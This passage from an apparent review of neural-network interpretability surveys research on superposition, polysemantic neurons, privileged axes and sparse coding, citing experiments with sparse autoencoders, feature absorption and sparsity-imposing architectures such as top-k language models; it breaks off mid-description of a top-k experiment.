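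Individual neurons are harder to match to features in later layers. Elhage and colleagues reported that many early neurons in InceptionV1 clearly correspond to features such as curves. But Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, illustrate polysemanticity with a visual neuron that responds strongly to parts of both cats and cars. Khosla and Williams write that most hidden units aren't meaningful as far as anyone can tell, although they still matter for performance.

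### Comparing neurons with rotated axes

Someone who looks through thousands of neurons will find some that seem meaningful, so it helps to compare the neurons with other axes in the same space. Khosla and Williams do this without having to name any features. They show the same images to two networks and calculate the correlation rᵢⱼ between the activations of neuron i in one and neuron j in the other. The *soft-matching score* is

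max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight on each pair. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and give every neuron in a network the same total weight. If the networks have equally many neurons, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. The researchers then gradually rotate the axes of one network. A rotation preserves every distance between activation patterns, so if the score falls, the networks must share something specific to their neurons.

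For example, suppose each of two networks has one neuron for cats and one for cars, and the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The score is 1, and a 45-degree rotation of one network lowers it to 0.71. But the scores are the same if both networks instead have one neuron for cats plus cars and another for cats minus cars. The test detects axes that recur between networks, whether or not those axes are monosemantic.

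In convolutional classifiers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, the score fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers, so neurons in late layers are not arbitrary axes. The same decline appeared for two ResNet20 networks with different random starting weights, for ResNet20 and a different architecture, and for networks trained on different sets of photographs.

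Not all neurons recur across networks, though. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, modified the score to let some neurons remain unmatched. They compared two copies of ResNet-18, another image classifier, at early, middle and late layers. Well-matched neurons had similar *maximally exciting images*, the images that activate a neuron most strongly, while the images for unmatched neurons differed. This makes it more plausible that the well-matched neurons do similar jobs in the two networks, but looking only at the strongest activations can miss weaker responses to other things.

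Brains also seem to have recurring axes. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report axes that are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes keep the number of active neurons low. Of their findings, this one most favours the argument from sparse coding because it associates the neurons' own axes with sparse activity, but it doesn't show that each axis carries one feature.

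Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, looked for features in brain scans of people viewing photographs. They found sparse components selective for faces, places, bodies, text and food in a visual pathway important for recognising objects. Some components in another pathway were harder to interpret. Each component is a weighted set of voxels, the small volumes a scanner measures, and each voxel contains many neurons, so the components are more like dictionary elements than like single neurons.

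### Rotations that later layers cannot undo

The example with a and b assumes that the next layer can undo the mixture. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how far this holds in a real classifier. They took a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied a random rotation to the weighted sums in its first layer, before the nonlinearity. They froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the layers above it, and continued this way through the network.

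Retraining did not undo the increase in errors, which was about as large as if the rotated layers had kept random, untrained weights. Rotating only one layer at a time still raised errors significantly, and the increase was larger for deeper layers. The first few layers were relatively resistant to rotation.

This is strong evidence against the view that neurons in deep layers are interchangeable with any other axes. One likely reason for the damage is that rotating the inputs to a nonlinearity can make the nonlinearity discard information, and the frozen layers couldn't adjust their biases to prevent this.

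But a random rotation mixes every neuron with nearly all the others, regardless of what the next layer computes. Training can instead put a few features on one neuron in a way the next layer can handle, as it did in the toy networks with too few neurons. So the failure to undo random rotations doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs while either maximising or minimising the soft-matching score between one layer and the same layer of a reference network. Whichever layer was compared, the networks that maximised the score were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

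They interpret this as support for the hypothesis that good axes help with the task when a nonlinearity makes rotations matter. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because the score also depends on which information the two layers share. Minimising the score could therefore harm accuracy by pushing a network away from useful information as well as from useful axes.

### Deep neurons depend on the layers below

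If the data and the task determined which feature each deep neuron represents, networks trained separately should end up with the same neurons in a different order. Brown and colleagues paired neurons between two trained copies of ResNet20 and measured how closely the pairs matched. The match stayed nearly constant as they widened the networks by a factor of up to 32. Except in the narrowest networks, neurons matched more closely between two untrained networks than between two trained ones.

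A lack of neurons may explain some polysemanticity, but there is no sign that widening these networks makes their neurons converge on one shared set of features. This evidence is indirect, since two networks could each have perfectly monosemantic neurons for different features. The comparison with untrained networks is also hard to interpret, because neurons with random weights may be more alike and therefore easier to match.

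A second experiment shows the influence of depth more directly. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a new network, and froze them. They then trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks made the later neurons of the two networks match significantly better, for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Both have *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output and so give later blocks fairly direct access to earlier activations.

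A deep neuron's inputs are themselves learned, so what it represents depends partly on what earlier neurons happened to learn, even when the data and the task are the same. Under suitable conditions, sparse coding recovers the same elements, up to order and scale, from any starting point, but nothing equivalent seems to hold for deeper layers.

### The same features in different mixtures

Neurons in two networks may also match poorly because the networks mix the same features differently. Longon and colleagues calculate how much this lowers the correlation between neurons. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best-matched neurons have a correlation of 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features. If one network groups features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other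 groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best-matched neurons share one feature and have a correlation of 0.5.

They then trained pairs of toy autoencoders on 64 features, each present 10% of the time, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, but they arranged their shared features differently. Almost every neuron's best match for those features was below 0.5. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, coming close to 1 with 32. It fell for those with 8, possibly because the two networks shared fewer features.

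They repeated the comparison on pairs of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 50,000 photographs.

| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | Agreement fell | Agreement rose |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Agreement rose | Agreement rose more |

The entries show the effect of replacing neurons with sparse autoencoder units in the comparison. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more complex and rarer features, which are more likely to share neurons. In the middle layer of ResNet50, features may already have been separate enough that the autoencoder's errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further.

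This fits the view that alignment declines with depth, and rare features did lead to sharing in the toy networks. But Longon and colleagues tested only two layers per network, and they acknowledge that the sparse autoencoders might have constructed new features instead of separating existing ones.

Superposition can distort even comparisons that ignore the choice of axes. One such method measures whether pairs of inputs that are represented similarly in one network are also represented similarly in another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected score for two networks that each represent the same n features as independent random mixtures in m neurons. When m is much smaller than n, the score is roughly m/n, so two networks with 1,000 neurons and the same 10,000 features would score only about 0.1. Networks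 that share only some features can score higher if they compress those features less. Weak agreement between deep layers is therefore poor evidence that they represent different things.

### The inputs to a language model's neurons

In a transformer, each block reads from and adds to the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that carries information from block to block. Feedforward neurons compute their activations from it. No nonlinearity acts separately on each number in the stream, so there is less reason to expect the stream's axes to align with features than to expect feedforward neurons to do so.

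de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested those axes in 12 language models. For each property of a text, they chose the axis with the strongest correlation on one set of examples, then measured the correlation on others. They did the same after random rotations. They also tried to match each axis of one model to an axis of another.

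| What the axes had to match | Average gain over random axes | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct categories (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |
| Axes of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |

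The gains are differences in correlation. For matches with other models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small but consistent advantage for the original axes. In the Pythia family of models, this advantage was close to zero before training and grew mostly in the later stages of training, so models largely learn it.

The researchers also searched for the best possible rotation, which gave much higher correlations with these properties in all 12 models. A single rotation for all the language tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. The best rotation sets a generous upper limit, because with hundreds of axes it can easily give each of about two dozen properties a good one. Even so, these features mostly don't lie on the stream's axes, so the neurons that read from it receive inputs in which features are already spread over many numbers.

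de Varda and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Khosla and colleagues for the finding that convolutional networks and sensory cortex are much closer to their best rotation than language models are. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine how well axes match across systems.

### Stacking sparse coding

Using sparse coding at every layer may not avoid the problem, because sparse coding recovers causes only when its input is a weighted sum of them. A layer of edge coefficients is less likely to meet this condition than an artificial mixture is. When a dog turns its head, for example, its snout activates different edge units, so no single pattern of coefficients represents a snout.

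Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2018), in *From biological vision to unsupervised hierarchical sparse coding*, trained a two-layer sparse coding model on 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people's faces. The first layer had 8 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, and the second had 16 filters that combined the first layer's outputs, so each covered 23 × 23 pixels of the photograph. Both layers were convolutional, so the same filter could represent an element anywhere in an image. The first layer learned edge-like filters, and the second learned more complex patterns. The researchers report that the second layer's units responded more to specific regions of the face.

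This suggests that sparse coding can build larger, recognisable parts from edges. However, the two layers differ from those of a deep classifier because there is no nonlinearity between them. The model reconstructs a photograph as D₁D₂a, where D₁ and D₂ are the two layers' dictionaries and a is the second layer's sparse code. The first layer's coefficients are D₂a, so the whole model is equivalent to one layer of sparse coding with the dictionary D₁D₂, and it is still trained to reconstruct pixels.

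Boutin and colleagues judged the second-layer units by their appearance and report no comparison with random combinations of those units. Such a comparison would be especially useful because every photograph showed a centred face, so even a random mixture of the learned patterns might have looked like part of a face.

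## How image patches differ from text and task inputs

Olshausen and Field's edges, like the face parts that Boutin and colleagues found, depend on the images as well as on the method. Small patches of photographs nearly meet the conditions under which sparse coding recovers the causes of its data, but the inputs to hidden layers in language models and agents often don't.

### What small patches of photographs are like

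A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives values close to zero across sky, skin or a wall, and large values at the border of an object. The distribution of these values therefore has a tall peak at zero and long tails. *Kernel Heterogeneity Improves Sparseness of Natural Images Representations* (2023) uses the term *spike and slab* for the same pattern in sparse coding's coefficients, where most are zero and the rest spread over a wide range. The sparsity penalty produces some of this pattern by itself, but photographs make it possible to reconstruct the patch with so many zeros.

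The large values mostly come from edges, and the same kind of edge can appear anywhere in a patch, since the photographer could have pointed the camera slightly to one side. This approximate translation symmetry makes image dictionaries repetitive. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, note that these dictionaries often contain similar edge detectors repeated at different positions, scales and orientations. Their model separates a filter's shape from its position, scale and orientation. With a single Gabor-like element, it outperformed standard sparse coding.

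The 192 elements of the 1996 dictionary may thus be close to one feature with a few adjustable properties. The symmetry also means that most elements are about equally common, because an edge in the top left corner of a patch is roughly as likely as one in the bottom right. (Orientation is less even, since edges in photographs tend to be horizontal or vertical.)

### Whitening, and a comparison with noise

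Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so raw patches vary much more in overall brightness than in fine detail. If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the variance is 1.95 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.05 along the direction of their difference. A dictionary that left out the difference would leave only 2.5% of the variance unexplained, even though the difference marks an edge. *Whitening* rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, and leaving out the difference then leaves 50% unexplained.

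Perrinet treats this kind of preprocessing as causing no loss of generality because it is reversible. But it changes which errors the loss function weights most heavily. That may be why Bell and Sejnowski obtained elements at different scales when they switched to Olshausen's filtered photographs.

Whitening also removes the correlations between pixels. White Gaussian noise is a useful comparison because, like the whitened patches, it has equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Rotating an orthogonal dictionary doesn't change the distribution of the noise's coefficients, so all such dictionaries have the same average penalty. For two coefficients with a variance of 1, the average sum of their absolute values is 1.60 at every angle.

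By contrast, rotation raised the penalty in the earlier two-neuron example because the features were rarely present. The edges in whitened photographs must likewise come from structure that correlations don't capture.

### Where the additive model fails for images

Sparse coding models a patch as a sum of elements, but the brightnesses of two objects don't add when one hides the other. A post of brightness 0.8 in front of a wall of brightness 0.5 gives pixels of 0.8, not 1.3. This does limited harm in a small patch, because one edge element can describe the step of 0.3 between post and wall. That element represents the boundary rather than either object.

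Lighting causes a different problem because it affects the whole patch. Mist lowers the contrast of everything in a patch, so the coefficients shrink together. Two coefficients may therefore be dependent even if their signs are unrelated, since both tend to be large in magnitude in sunlit patches and small in misty ones. With a fixed sparsity penalty, the same edge may activate a unit in sunlight and none in mist.

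The elements also change with the size of the dictionary. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work on patches of 12 × 12 pixels. Sparse coding learns mostly Gabor functions from these patches when the dictionary has at most 144 elements, one per pixel, and also learns corners, curves, crosses and spots with a contrasting surround when it has more. In the paper's own convolutional dictionaries, which had 16 to 256 filters, the variety stopped growing after a certain point and further filters looked redundant.

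The penalty can produce corner units because, where two strokes meet, one corner unit can have a smaller total coefficient than two edge units, as the element for both pixels did in the earlier three-element example. So there is no fixed answer to whether the features of that patch are two edges or one corner. Even for images, which are a favourable case, whether each feature has its own unit depends partly on how many units the modeller allows.

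### Features with a long tail of frequencies

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites measurements in which a token's frequency in text is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. If features follow the same pattern and the most common of 10,000 features occurs in 10% of inputs, the second occurs in 5%, the third in 3.3% and so on. The top 100 then account for 53% of all occurrences, and the last one occurs in one input in 100,000.

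The condition of having at least one unit per cause fails here. A larger dictionary may not fix this, because the new units need not represent the missing features. Suppose two common features each already have a unit and occur together in one in a thousand inputs. With λ = 0.1 and features of strength 1 at right angles, adding a unit for the pair would lower the sparse coding objective by 0.056 each time they occur together. Adding a unit for a missing feature would lower it by 0.90 each time that feature occurs. But if the missing feature occurs in only one in a million inputs, the pair's unit lowers the average objective about 60 times as much, so the dictionary gains a unit for the pair instead of the missing feature.

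Experiments provide evidence of the bias towards common features. In synthetic tests that the survey describes, sparse autoencoders recovered frequent features better than rare ones. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real word frequencies. They recorded which of 10,000 common words, excluding words such as "the", appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained an autoencoder to reproduce these lists through a narrow hidden layer.

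In a version with 800 hidden units, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level, and about 5,400 were in neither group. These proportions may not carry over from a small autoencoder to a language model, but they show that one layer can represent common and rare features very differently.

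### Features that imply one another

Every dog is an animal, so the feature "dog" never appears without "animal". Suppose animals appear in 25% of inputs and dogs in 5%, and the two features have orthogonal directions of length one. We want a dictionary with one element for each feature, but a dictionary with one element for "animal" and another for the sum of the two directions reconstructs every input equally well.

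| Input | Total coefficient size, "animal" and "dog" units | Total coefficient size, "animal" and "animal plus dog" units |
|---|---|---|
| An animal other than a dog (20%) | 1 | 1 |
| A dog (5%) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty. Its "animal" unit is active for cats, horses and sparrows but inactive for dogs, because the other unit already supplies the animal direction. The causes here are rare and each has a unit, but they depend on each other too much for sparse coding to separate them.

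Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with four units on four synthetic features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only alongside the common one, the common feature's unit stopped responding when both were present, as in the table.

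Chanin and colleagues also traced an example of absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One autoencoder unit responded to words that start with S but did not activate for "short", which had its own unit. The "short" unit's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's similarity. But the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" unit, the unit no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

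These gaps are hard to notice. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a unit that is active for 95% of words starting with S and silent for an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate it most would call it monosemantic. The absorption is often partial, so the main unit is weakly active and another unit makes up the difference.

A narrower dictionary has a different problem, because one unit may have to represent two features. Suppose one unit has to represent both "animal" and "dog", at the same frequencies as before. A unit for "animal" alone leaves an average squared error of 0.050. Adding the dog direction to its element, at 0.24 times the strength of the animal direction, lowers the error to 0.038, the minimum for one unit. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder on data with these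 frequencies and measured a dog-to-animal ratio of about a quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in the tests, because mixing in the dog direction doesn't make the unit active more often. So a dictionary with too few units mixes the two features, and one with enough units leaves gaps.

### Features that occur together

Most correlated features are less strictly linked than dogs and animals. Snow and skiing often appear in the same passage, but either can appear alone. Chanin and colleagues also tested this weaker dependence with two features and one unit. The unit mixed the features under a weak penalty and represented only one under a strong penalty. When the features tended not to appear together, the unit included the second feature with a negative sign, and strengthening the penalty did not change this. With two units, the autoencoder recovered both features despite the correlation.

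That last result helps in practice only if a dictionary can have enough units. To test this, they trained autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 units on activations from Gemma 2 2B, added 64 units to each, and trained further. If the old units had contained parts of features that the new units now represented, the old units should have shifted along the new units' directions. This shift was much larger in narrow autoencoders, but even in the widest it was larger than expected for random directions. It is unclear how much this matters at large widths, because the test measures an average shift and doesn't identify which features were mixed.

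Correlation between features also changes the effect of superposition. In the toy networks with independent features, overlap between features was noise that the output ReLUs had to remove. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can help reconstruction. In their Wikipedia autoencoder, "December" overlaps with "Christmas", so when both words occur in a passage, one strengthens the reconstruction of the other. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly in isolation, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the result. When those surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

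The months formed a circle, and months that often appear together lay close to each other. No two were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered them, explaining 98% of their variance.

Narrow layers and weight decay both favour this arrangement. When a network relies on ReLUs to remove interference, each word it represents needs a direction of roughly length one, so the sum of squared weights grows with the number of words. If it instead projects the data onto the m main directions of variation, the sum is only m. Prieto and colleagues saw the arrangement change with the number of hidden units, using 12 synthetic features correlated in a ring. With fewer than 6 hidden units, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it stored them in opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own orthogonal direction.

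In the earlier toy networks, the best candidates for sharing were features that rarely occur together, whereas here words with related meanings overlap because they often occur together. Both could happen in one network, since the networks in this study still used ReLUs to remove the harmful part of the overlap. The hidden layer was linear, so the study concerns directions, not neurons. But if a layer stores December and Christmas in overlapping directions, sparse coding of its activations may favor combining them, as with the corner and its two edges.

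### Continuous variables

Some properties, such as compass direction, are not simply present or absent. A layer can represent a direction by the sine and cosine of its angle, but neither value alone identifies the direction, because a cosine of 0.5 fits both 60 and 300 degrees.

A sparse code with non-negative coefficients represents the circle by placing elements around it and using the nearest one or two. For a direction halfway between two elements, the coefficients that reproduce it exactly add up to 1.41 with four elements, 1.08 with eight, and 1.004 with 36. Because finer divisions have a lower penalty, sparse coding tends to keep dividing the circle as long as it has spare units. The assumption that the data have a fixed list of causes fails here. A unit for "about 40 degrees" is easy to name, but the number of such units depends on the size of the dictionary.

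Edges, too, vary continuously in position, orientation and scale, according to *Feature detection using spikes*, which concludes that a dictionary robust to those changes must have far more elements than the image has dimensions. A catalogue of edge detectors is therefore a sample from a continuum of possible edges. Vision researchers can accept this easily because they already know which properties vary.

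A network trained on a task may use variables that nobody has listed. Prieto and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict the compass direction from one large American city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations between cities to learn from. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe fitted on some cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of others. When the researchers kept only the activation directions that carry the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing those directions instead reduced it to 22%. The useful variables were two coordinates, and a dictionary with a unit for each region of the map would have described them poorly.

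Agents that control a body receive mostly continuous inputs. A robot's elbow always has some angle, so the feature is never absent. An L1 penalty may therefore favour a mixed code, as it did for the two evenly spread variables in the earlier example. Variables that limit each other, such as a pendulum's position and speed, are another difficulty.

### Are activations sparse sums of features at all?

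All this assumes that a hidden layer's activations are weighted sums of a few feature directions. Deng and colleagues also tested that assumption with their 2023 measures of feature sparsity. The two best measures clearly separated three synthetic datasets made of sparse sums from three that were not. Every layer they examined in four versions of BERT looked sparser than the control data.

Deng and colleagues note that sparse sums start to look Gaussian when there are far more features than dimensions, which is the case that matters most in language models. A layer with a huge number of features could therefore fail their test even if its activations were sparse sums. Passing the test is also limited evidence, since the measures count active features correctly only if the activations are sparse sums.

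A later control by Gao and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 Small's activations with Gaussian data of the same dimension. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, their sparse autoencoders' error scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.26 for the activations and −0.04 for the Gaussian data. Excluding a constant term in their fits, a dictionary ten times wider would cut the error by about 45% for the activations and 9% for the Gaussian data. Language model activations therefore have much more structure for a dictionary to find than noise does. But some error may remain however wide the dictionary is, and Gao and colleagues suggest that activations also contain an unstructured component. The survey also describes a proposal by Engels and colleagues (2025) that activations are the sum of a sparse part and a dense part that no small set of directions can capture.

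Even activations that are exact sparse sums may not reveal their features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that when two features with opposite directions occur together, as in the earlier example of two features in one hidden unit, an autoencoder recovers values that are too small. A solver with the right dictionary would do no better, because the activations no longer contain the missing information. Cui and colleagues prove that the features can be fully recovered when they are so rare that two almost never occur together. Their theory also assumes that features are independent and equally common, which describes text poorly.

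The survey describes an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept parts of sparse autoencoders at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. When a language model described the units and predicted their activity from the descriptions, these autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. If units with largely random directions can be almost as easy to describe as those in fully trained autoencoders, a good description is weak evidence that a unit matches one of the network's own features.

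## Experiments that impose sparsity on task-trained networks

Researchers have also tested the transfer argument directly by forcing task-trained networks to be sparse and then examining their neurons. Some used toy networks with known features, and others used language models. Different experiments imposed sparsity on activations, on weights or on the choice of which neurons to run. The results range from a separate neuron for nearly every feature to no clear improvement.

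### An L1 penalty in narrow networks

The simplest intervention adds to the task loss an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, with strength λ. This removes superposition from the narrow toy networks of Elhage and colleagues but raises the loss, though they don't give figures.

The earlier example of two features in one hidden unit shows how this can happen. Suppose both features are rare, each occurring with probability p, the unit stores each at full strength, and errors in the second feature count I times as much as errors in the first. Adding the second feature to the unit lowers the error by about Ip/3 and raises the penalty by about λp/2. The added penalty is therefore larger than the reduction in error whenever I is below 1.5λ, however rare the features are. With λ = 0.2, the best network leaves out the second feature if its importance is below 0.3.

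The unit then becomes monosemantic, but only because the network has stopped representing the other feature. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe the penalty as removing features below some threshold of importance, especially those that don't align with neurons.

They also expect a weak penalty to reduce superposition a little while barely raising the loss, because training should settle at an amount of superposition where a small change in either direction hardly affects the loss.

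### Negative biases in wide networks

A layer with more neurons than features can represent every feature. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger studied this case in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their main networks used 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a 64-dimensional mixture, with an average of eight features per input. These networks reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

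The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. As in the earlier toy networks, a negative bias filters out weak false signals from overlapping features.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1, about eight times the typical size of a neuron's weighted sum at that stage. No neuron could fire at first, so the loss provided no gradient for training. A small weight decay on the biases moved them slowly towards zero until some neurons began to fire and learning started. The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimised the task loss alone.

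To measure monosemanticity, they presented one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic. This measure is close to the definition of alignment, but it requires knowing the features, which is possible only with synthetic data.

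Networks that started with negative biases became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their losses were comparable to the other networks' losses. An L1 penalty on activations gave similar results at its best strength. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic.

Even these networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to many features. Together, these neurons slightly raised every output in proportion to the strength of its feature, which improved the estimates a little. Since this adjustment is almost linear, it needs only about as many neurons as the input has dimensions.

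The networks that started with negative biases had slightly higher losses than those that didn't at widths of 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly lower losses at widths above 512. Monosemantic neurons became less common as features became more frequent, and almost none remained when an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions.

The exact tie in loss was specific to the task. When networks computed absolute values, the more monosemantic ones had lower losses. They were also harder to obtain on that task, because negative initial biases worked reliably only with slower weight decay or a higher learning rate. Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer, later argued that these results would not carry over to language models, which are trained on cross-entropy.

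Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing a random set of connections before training. Removing even a modest share of them raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

### Soft sparsity and a single active neuron

The first interventions in language models changed the activation function. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper led by Nelson Elhage, used a function that multiplies each neuron's weighted sum x by its softmax, which is eˣ divided by the total of eˣ over all the neurons. For three neurons with sums of 4, 2 and 0, the activations are 3.47, 0.23 and 0, so the strongest neuron suppresses the others. If all three have sums of 2, each activation is only 0.67. This discourages spreading a feature over several neurons.

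Jermyn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that architecture can affect how monosemantic neurons are. Lower activations can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them, a drawback that Elhage's group acknowledged and that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) describe in *Sparse Transformer*. In the example above, the second neuron's activation of 0.23 looks negligible, but later weights can amplify it. The cleaner-looking neurons may therefore account for only part of what the layer represents.

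Bricken and colleagues imposed much stricter sparsity, down to one active neuron at a time. They had expected a language model without superposition to perform badly but still be valuable for research. They reported that this limit eliminated superposition but that neurons stayed polysemantic, so they concluded that the approach was fundamentally non-viable.

The researchers published no figures for these experiments, such as the share of neurons that were polysemantic or the increase in loss. Their argument rests mainly on the four-feature calculation described earlier.

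Allowing only one active neuron is also an unusual form of sparsity. Apart from differences in activation strength, a layer with 512 neurons and one active at a time can only sort its inputs into 512 groups. A word in a sentence has a language, a grammatical role and a topic at once, and a single neuron would have to represent whatever combination occurs. Neurons in such a layer could easily be polysemantic even if they would not be in a layer that allowed several to be active.

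### Routing tokens to experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides a feedforward layer into blocks of neurons called experts, and a small routing network selects a few experts for each token. The routing is sparse, but all the neurons inside a selected expert can be active.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. In an ordinary layer, every neuron takes the same computation whether or not it fires, so having features share neurons saves computation. If only the neurons that fire required computation, sharing would save almost none. A neuron shared by 50 features, each present in 0.1% of inputs, would fire on about 5% of inputs, and 50 separate neurons would have about the same total activity. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to this case because they skip all the neurons in the experts they don't select.

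The idea that sparse routing aligns neurons with features is still mostly a theoretical prediction. Korznikov and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2026) for the finding that units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. One possible reason is that each expert still has too few neurons for the features it must represent. For example, an expert with 1,000 neurons that handled all French text would presumably have to represent many more than 1,000 features.

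### Keeping only the strongest activations

A *top-k* activation function keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Unlike a penalty, it puts a fixed limit on how many units each input can activate.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied top-k to the outputs of whole transformer layers rather than to feedforward neurons. This gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because top-k acts on its individual axes. They trained models with 8 to 24 layers and a width of 1,024 or 2,048 on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. All but the last two layers kept only 64 activations per token, a limit they phased in over the first fifth of training.

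Entropy measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over the vocabulary. In the top-k models, it was between 6 and 7 in every sparse layer. In the ordinary models, it started at 9.3 to 9.5, fell sharply after the first few layers, and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. With natural logarithms, a unit that responded equally to 665 of the 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of 6.5, and one that responded equally to about 12,000 would have 9.4.

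The units had clearly become more selective, but they were not necessarily monosemantic. A unit that responds equally to ten unrelated tokens has an entropy of only 2.3. A second measure, based on the similarity between a unit's preferred tokens, has a related weakness, because it is low whenever all pairs of tokens are about equally similar, even if they are all dissimilar.

Takahashi and colleagues found single units with recognisable meanings. One unit represented "work" at the same position in the residual stream across layers, and amplifying it made the model write about work. This shows that useful units exist, but not how common they are.

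The cost was considerable. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower values are better. The figures below are for models with 24 layers.

| Test | Ordinary, width 1,024 | Ordinary, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 15.99 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 56.3% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
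| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 32.1% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 31.6% | 38.8% | 35.1% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the largest model's accuracy losses as just a few points. That is fair for some tests, but its ARC-Easy score fell by 31 points, most of the way to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the width let the model match the narrower ordinary model's perplexity on web text, but not its ARC-Easy score or its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Models with the same training loss can therefore differ greatly in ability.

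### Top-k on feedforward neurons

Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying top-k to the neurons themselves. They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The feedforward layers had between 256 and 16,384 neurons. The limit on active neurons was 8, 16, 32 or 64, and one model of each width had no limit. All the models used the same random seed and order of training data.

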